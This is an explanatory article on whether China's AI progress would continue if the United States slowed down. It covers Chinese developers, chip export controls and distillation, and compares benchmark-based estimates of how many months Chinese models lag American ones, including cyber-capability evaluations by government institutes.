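# Claims that China's AI development will not slow, and how Chinese AI progress is assessed

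## What the claim says and what it would take to establish it

In American debates on artificial intelligence (AI), opponents of limits on its development often argue that China would carry on regardless. They use this argument against every form of restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on AI development, whether a full pause, a delay before companies release new models, or "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said on CNN in September 2026, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." According to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he was answering a question about a call for a slowdown that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published a day earlier. Amodei accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why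 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their present lead.

The claim usually combines three statements: Chinese AI is advancing fast, it would keep advancing at that pace whatever Washington did, and Beijing would not choose to slow down even if the United States did. Speakers tend to move between these statements without saying so. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a common intuition that China would keep roughly its current speed after an American slowdown and eventually take the lead. People who expect this are assuming that a speed observed under one set of conditions would continue under another.

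A Chinese laboratory can slow down without choosing to. Suppose that it wants to train the largest model it can, with its government's encouragement, and rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre. If the US government then bars Chinese customers from that data centre, the laboratory slows down because it lacks chips, even though it still wants to go at full speed. Something close to this happened in late 2026. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come late. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and neither man announced a decision to hold back.

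Speed, self-sufficiency and willingness to accept a limit can also combine in other ways. A laboratory that improves quickly by training on an American model's answers would slow down if the American company stopped releasing better models. A laboratory that uses only Chinese chips and its own data might be entirely independent of Washington but advance slowly. A country's laboratories could be both fast and self-sufficient while its government was willing to accept a limit, provided that its rival accepted the same limit and each side could check that the other was complying.

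### The developers

The best-known Chinese models come from competing companies, although talking about what "China" will do suggests a single national project. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology firms, with state support making them more competitive.

Four of these companies are start-ups: DeepSeek, which became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models; and MiniMax. The other main developers are large, established firms: Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tencent; and Xiaomi, best known for its phones.

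Mint explains that the start-ups are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise the money they need to operate. They therefore have a commercial reason to keep moving quickly, whatever Beijing prefers. The large firms can wait longer because they have other income, are believed to hold large stocks of advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, and have first access to the best Chinese-made chips.

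The state is still heavily involved. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised computing power, local pilot zones, and public laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI. Unlike a state project in the strict sense, this support has no single budget or single plan for building the most capable model. RAND also finds some of it wasteful, for instance in how it distributes AI chips among companies.

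### Compute, export controls, open weights and distillation

The "frontier" consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. To reach it, a developer needs large amounts of "compute", the processing power for training and running AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, and the United States and its allies limit sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Much of the debate is about these limits, known as "export controls". Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling chips before rules took effect, buying smuggled chips, and using data centres abroad. RAND concluded in 2025 that the controls held Chinese developers back but were unlikely to halt their progress.

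Most leading Chinese models are "open-weight", as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt pointed out at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to International Business Times' *'Marathon At F1 Speed'*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, run and adapt the model. This helps Chinese companies reach foreign users. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a figure from the magazine Fortune that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. But a high download count doesn't show that a model is highly capable, because a cheap model of middling ability may also be very popular. Publishing the parameters also allows outsiders to test a model without relying on the company's own account of it.

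"Distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly use it to make small models out of their own large ones. It becomes "adversarial" when the owner of the other model forbids it. Distillation is one part of "fast following", which covers all the ways a later developer gains from an earlier one. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. The follower can use methods the leader has already proven, buy training data for much less a few months later, read what the leader's researchers publish, or steal secrets.

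### Events from October 2022 to December 2026

The controls on chips, the Chinese releases and the diplomacy between the two governments have overlapped for four years.

- October 2022: The United States introduces export controls on advanced AI chips for China. Data centres in Southeast Asia then rent out more and more computing capacity to Chinese customers, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.
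- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which is more cost-effective than similar American models, and stock markets fall around the world. In the same month the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls that the US government never enforces.
- April 2025: At a meeting of the Politburo on AI, President Xi Jinping calls for "self-reliance" and for hardware and software under Chinese control.
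- December 2025 to January 2026: President Donald Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department then drops its presumption of refusal and reviews applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, among them a ceiling on Chinese shipments of half the quantity that goes to American customers.
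- April to August 2026: DeepSeek previews its V4 model in April. Z.ai follows with GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot with Kimi K3 and Alibaba with a preview of Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Z.ai again with GLM-5.3 in August. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) gives the sequence.
- September 2026: On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. Amodei's call for pacing follows on 12 September, and two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answers a question about such calls with a warning against "fearmongering", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Late in the month Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree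 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to chips. Data centres anywhere in the world now come under a licence requirement if they offer Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.
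- 17 November 2026: Nvidia confirms that it has stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China. It does not explain why.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says afterwards that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
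- December 2026: Senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong reject the American executives' calls for a slowdown but see room for cooperation on safety, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### Evidence for the trend

The statement about the trend is the easiest of the three to check. Researchers can give the same tests to Chinese and American models and compare the results by release date. They can also count inputs such as chips, money and research staff, although inputs show what a company could attempt rather than what it has achieved.

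A model's rank depends on its competitors' progress as well as its developer's. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. The Korea Times attributes the fall to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Neither rank shows how fast Moonshot was improving. Similarly, fast progress in China does not necessarily narrow the gap with the United States, which stays the same if both countries advance at the same speed.

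Qian describes three common errors in American talk about Chinese AI: people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole field. As an example of the second error, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but abundant power does not make up for missing chips. Predictions by company heads also need care. When Elon Musk said in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long. Tang may be right, but he runs a company that has to attract investors.

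### Evidence for independence

Independence is harder to establish because the United States has never slowed its AI development for long enough to show how Chinese laboratories would respond. Researchers have to estimate the response from how much Chinese compute depends on chips that Washington can cut off, how much Chinese models gain from American ones, and how quickly Chinese substitutes could make up for the loss.

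The phrase "whatever Washington did" also covers two different policies. Washington can restrict Chinese laboratories, as it does with export controls, or restrain American ones. Tencent's delay is good evidence that export controls can slow a Chinese developer, and so counts against independence in its broad form. It is weak evidence about the effect of pacing in the United States, which would not restrict Tencent's supply of chips. Pacing would affect Chinese developers mainly by giving them fewer new American models and methods to learn from, and the size of that effect depends on how much they now gain from fast following. Anyone who asserts independence therefore needs to say which policy they mean, and whether Washington would combine the two.

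### Evidence for intention

Speeches, plans, budgets and laws are all evidence of what Beijing wants. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and according to RAND, its economic targets are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. These targets are strong evidence that Beijing wants AI to grow, but weaker evidence that it would refuse any limit on the most powerful models. RAND notes that Chinese leaders talk mostly about economic and industrial uses, whereas the debate in Washington sometimes focuses on a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A government with China's stated goals could promote AI in factories and hospitals and still accept such a limit, though the targets don't show that it would.

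Actions are more informative than targets, especially when they involve a sacrifice. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, although its own companies are short of compute, because it wants them to use Chinese processors. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 of these chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Beijing accepted short-term harm to its developers in order to become more self-reliant. This shows that it does not put the speed of its laboratories above every other aim, though it is not a sign of concern about AI safety.

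The specific proposal Beijing would be refusing also matters. A Chinese official who rejects an American executive's public appeal has not rejected a treaty that binds both countries. When American politicians make the claim about China's intentions, they are usually talking about a slowdown by the United States alone. Evidence about that case does not settle what China would do under a mutual agreement, or vice versa.

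### Why "no sign of slowing" is weaker than "will not slow"

"No sign of slowing" describes the past, and its value as evidence depends on whether a slowdown would have been visible by then. A slowdown in AI takes time to appear, because a model released in December was trained on chips its developer obtained months earlier. The November 2026 rule also gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, and the large Chinese firms can draw on their stockpiles in the meantime. An observer who looked only at new releases at the end of 2026 could honestly report no sign of slowing, even though Tencent had already told analysts to expect a slowdown.

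"Will not slow" is a forecast, and in the American debate it has to hold even if the United States restrains its own AI development, which has not yet happened. The record of Chinese progress comes from years in which American companies were advancing as fast as they could and Chinese companies could learn from each new model. For most of that time, Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad with little difficulty. A long run of good results under those conditions is evidence for the trend, but it cannot by itself show how Chinese developers would fare if the conditions changed.

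## Tests of Chinese models and the lag in months

Researchers usually express the distance between Chinese and American AI as a lag in months, which is how long ago the leading country's best model first reached the level of the follower's current best model. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model in April that does as well on tests as an American model from the previous August, the lag is eight months. The forward-looking gap, by contrast, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is a forecast, because it depends on how fast the follower improves from now on.

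Researchers estimate a model's level by combining its results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because nobody can measure that level directly. Much of this work comes from four organisations: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce; the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government; Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress; and Artificial Analysis, the company whose index ranked Kimi K3 third in July 2026. Estimates of Chinese models' lag from their tests in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to more than eight months, mainly because the tests differed.

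### From test scores to months

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how the calculation works. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of abstract puzzles. A few outside parties may have seen that set.

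A plain average of the scores would depend heavily on how hard each benchmark happened to be, and it could not compare models that had taken different tests. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

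p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time, and its chances rise as its ability rises above the difficulty. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and weighted the five fields equally.

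Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio between their odds is the same for every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 has 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's odds of solving any given task.

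If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 per cent of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 12.5 gives V4 odds of 0.32 to 1, or a success rate of about 24 per cent. On a much easier task, which GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time, V4 still succeeds in about 89 per cent of attempts. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a much larger gap in success rates on harder tasks.

Only one of the nine benchmarks, a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 solved everything, shows an odds ratio as large as 12.5. On the cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the tasks and V4 solved 32 per cent, an odds ratio of about five. One reason the ratios on single benchmarks are smaller is that a benchmark includes tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do, which brings the two models' averages closer together.

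To estimate the lag in months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits a straight line for each country through the models that set a new national record. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, a little over eight months before V4. The lines for the two countries were also roughly eight months apart.

The statistical error in V4's score is small by comparison. CAISI puts it at plus or minus 28 points. The American frontier gained about 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

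### Why DeepSeek's figures imply two months and CAISI's eight

DeepSeek published its own test results alongside the model. CAISI read those results as placing V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then only about two months old. CAISI's scores for three of the models, in per cent, show where its assessment differs from DeepSeek's.

| Benchmark | Field | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
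|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held-out | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |

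V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics tests. These tests come from school and university competitions, and by 2026 every leading model scored above 90 per cent on them, so they could no longer distinguish between those models. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 was 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5.

The two software tests are the most useful to compare because they cover the same field. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the held-out one. This pattern would be expected if DeepSeek had trained V4 towards the public test, either deliberately or because its training data included the questions. But the secrecy of the held-out test can't fully explain V4's results, because V4 also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public. That benchmark consists of difficult hacking challenges that take many steps, and Chinese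 models have often been weak at this kind of work.

CAISI found the same pattern in July 2026 when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.8 per cent on one public mathematics test, above the 95.0 per cent of Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

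American companies train towards tests as well. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on Z.ai's August model, describes the practice as standard in the industry and notes that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Training towards tests therefore distorts estimates of the lag only to the extent that Chinese laboratories do more of it, or gain more from it, than American ones. The results on PortBench suggest that they do. Distillation from American models could also raise scores on familiar tests more than on new ones.

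### Objections to CAISI's method

An evaluator could pick tests on which a foreign model does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. One of its charts shows only tests on which V4 trails, but the eight-month figure comes from the full set.

A tester can also get poor results by running a model badly. CAISI ran V4 on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. For GLM-5.2 it also used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. These checks suggest that CAISI ran the models properly on tests made up of single questions, but they are weaker evidence for tasks in which a model works as an "agent", taking many steps and using software tools. V4 fell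 furthest behind on tasks of that kind. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and the same budget. That is a fair comparison, but it would lower scores more for a model that depends more on its developer's own software. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. If each field counts equally, three of the nine tests that V4 took (ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the cyber benchmark) make up half of the total, and V4 was far behind on all three. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from a sample of the tasks. A developer who cared mainly about science and mathematics could calculate a much shorter lag from the same results. No choice of weights is neutral, but weighting the fields equally at least avoids adjusting the weights to get a particular answer.

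The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability in every field. A model that is excellent at competition mathematics and poor at hacking does not fit that assumption well. CAISI chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch's method adds a second number for each benchmark, its "slope", which describes how sharply scores rise with ability.

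Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench results because the questions must stay secret for the test to remain held-out. CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the export controls on chips, so a sceptic might suspect that it wants to show that American policy works. Epoch AI has no such role and reached almost the same result, scoring V4 at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index.

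Epoch's scores point to a weakness in how people use the eight-month figure. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and readers took its lag for China's. But two other Chinese models from the same month, GLM-5.1 (150.9) and Kimi K2.6 (151.0), scored slightly higher than V4 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 lagged by between five and six and a half months. The margins of error for V4 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the small difference in score shortened the lag by two months or more.

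### Kimi K3 and the choice of index

The estimates diverged most over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says the model went straight into the top tier, after American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That article's headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

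Within days of Kimi K3's release, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated its lag on two indexes. The analyst took the American record-holders that scored just below and just above Kimi K3 and counted the months since each had come out. This gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, with a central estimate of about 1.5, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

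The indexes differ in what they count. Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights by hand, and agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of its index. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly. Epoch uses item response theory to combine whatever benchmark results exist for each model, accounting for each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates models of similar strength. Kimi K3 is very good at the agentic and coding tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index but much weaker at advanced mathematics, which counts for more in Epoch's.

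At that point Epoch had not published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from Epoch's first test results and some of Moonshot's own. Epoch later gave the model 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). The lag therefore remains 4.4 to 5.3 months, but its central value is about 4.9 instead of 5.3. Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of roughly seven and four months. Even the shorter of these is more than twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

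Moonshot's own comparison was more favorable to its model, as DeepSeek's had been. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none covered cyber security, biology, chemistry or very long texts.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model's preliminary Epoch score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, Kimi K3 was roughly what observers should have expected from China in July 2026, and the surprise came from the indexes on which it did unusually well. Mowshowitz also thought it performed better on benchmarks than in practical use.

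### Epoch's record since 2023

Epoch AI, which has the longest consistent series, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and worked out how long ago the leading American model last had that score, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, so the average excludes Chinese models from 2026, although people still quote it as if it were current.

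Epoch's newer scores extend the comparison to later models. Each Chinese model below had the highest Chinese score when it was released. The last column shows how much earlier the American record-holders scoring just above and just below it were released.

| Chinese model | Release | Epoch score | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
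| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

These figures are all for release days, when the lag is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a Chinese model sets a new record. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag had reached seven to eight months. The next day, Kimi K3 cut it to about five months. People can therefore make the lag look smaller or larger by choosing whether to quote it just after a Chinese release or two months later.

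Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, by an average of four months since January 2026. This is close to a comparison of the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The American frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 8 points would normally take almost seven months. A lag in months does not convert exactly into a difference in points, and here the lag makes the open-weight models look closer to the frontier.

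The forward-looking gap was longer. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line on Epoch's index and found that it would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic launched the model to selected users in April 2026, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. The steeper trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave gaps of 8 to 9 months. In July 2026 it was therefore consistent to say that Kimi K3 matched American models from February or March and that China might need until the following winter to match the best American model of April.

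### Cyber security

Governments test models' hacking ability most closely because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whoever releases it. In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of the lag. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

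The estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills. GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and V4 fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI, another government body, independently matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in cyber security. UK AISI found a somewhat longer lag on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving one isolated problem.

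UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot had published the model's parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the strongest American models.

In the ExploitBench test, a model tries to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious stage is making the target computer run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

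The institutes also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The institutes placed Kimi K3 on their trend chart using only ExploitBench, so its position is less certain than that of other models, and they gave no lag in months. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from them. The simulated network also had no defenders. These limitations do not account for the gap between scores of 0 and 20. But one successful attack in ten attempts is enough to matter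 for security, because a model well behind the frontier can still be able to attack a small, poorly defended company.

### Unreleased models, cost and uneven skills

In public tests, a capability counts from the day a company releases the model, but companies often have better models in-house. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 argues that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the true lag. But Chinese laboratories also hold models before release, and outsiders rarely know for how long, so the lag should be corrected only by the difference between the two countries' delays.

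Release delays distort rankings more than they distort the lag in months. Kimi K3 ranked so high in July partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released the models they were working on, as scaling01 suspected at the time.

Cost can bias the comparison in either direction. A Chinese model that is eight months behind may still be the better purchase. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability at a competitive price, on tasks that both could solve. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The lag might shrink if researchers compared what each country's models could do for the same amount of money.

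The lag in months might be larger if the tests compared how much computing each model needs to reach the same result. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 judges that it needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model at once, and no benchmark in these indexes measures that limit.

Large differences between skills also cannot be seen in a single figure for the lag. When human judges compared web-page designs, Kimi K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and every other model. The Decoder reported that this was the first time a Chinese model had led that ranking. According to the same article, Kimi K3 scored about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90. Interconnects expects GLM-5.3, too, to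 be narrower than the leading American models, with its strength concentrated in coding.

The skills that matter most in a debate about restraint are dangerous ones, such as hacking, and those that could speed up AI research. Kimi K3 was weak at the dangerous skills, but it matched Fable 5 on one skill that could speed up research, writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. Such code makes experiments with new models faster and cheaper.

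### Whether the lag is shrinking

The clearest evidence that the lag shrank comes from cyber security, where UK AISI used the same method throughout and estimated a lag of 6–10 months in 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026. American models also improved in the meantime: The Decoder noted that CAISI's trend lines rose for both countries, with Chinese models consistently below. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon vanish, but UK AISI's two ranges overlap and cannot support that extrapolation.

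CAISI's general figures also fell. It put V4 about eight months behind, and two months later it matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the tests, because the GLM-5.2 evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2 and with it the whole field of abstract reasoning, in which V4 had done poorly. CAISI's results from 2025 don't help to extend the series. Its November evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking used other benchmarks and gave no figure in months, though it found the model weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at agentic tasks (CAISI, 2025).

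The lag on Epoch's index has risen and fallen without a steady trend. It fell from about eight months at the end of 2025 to about five in July 2026, but DeepSeek-R1 had been closer to the frontier 18 months earlier, as had one of Alibaba's models in the summer of 2025. scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross on that index, but on the Artificial Analysis index they cross in late 2027 if both trends continue.

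Chinese models seem closest to catching up with American ones when raw scores are compared. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) summarised Stanford University's annual AI Index Report as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. That same month, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the American lead was six to nine months. Both statements can be true, because models that are months apart can have similar scores on tests that are fairly easy for both.

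Robert Lea, an analyst at the financial research service Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind the best US ones, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. His widely quoted estimate, reported in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, compares scores on LiveBench, a general test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. This gap in scores on one benchmark can't be converted into months. Only 3 of the 15 highest-ranked models on LiveBench were Chinese.

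By late November, the Artificial Analysis index, which had shown the smallest lag in July, showed Chinese models far behind. Early in the year the gap was only 3 points, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives scores of 50 for Z.ai's GLM-5 and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. In between, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The gap therefore grew from 3 points to 18 partly because the method changed, but new American models also contributed.

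Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind the frontier. The "up to nine months" in its headline is a projection of how chip rules and stronger defences against distillation might affect Chinese laboratories, whereas the Epoch figure compares two existing models.

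## Chips, data centres and money

Kimi K3 came within about five months of the American frontier, although the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how this is possible by comparing chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one excellent product, but at higher cost and with little capacity left to try out new ones. AI companies likewise use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country's stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its best model, but a better guide to how many laboratories can work near the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

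### Counting the chips

Analysts add up different chips in "H100-equivalents" (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5. This measure excludes software and memory, which can matter just as much. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the H200, but it moves data to and from its memory so quickly that it may be better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

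ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that Chinese companies obtained from four sources, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
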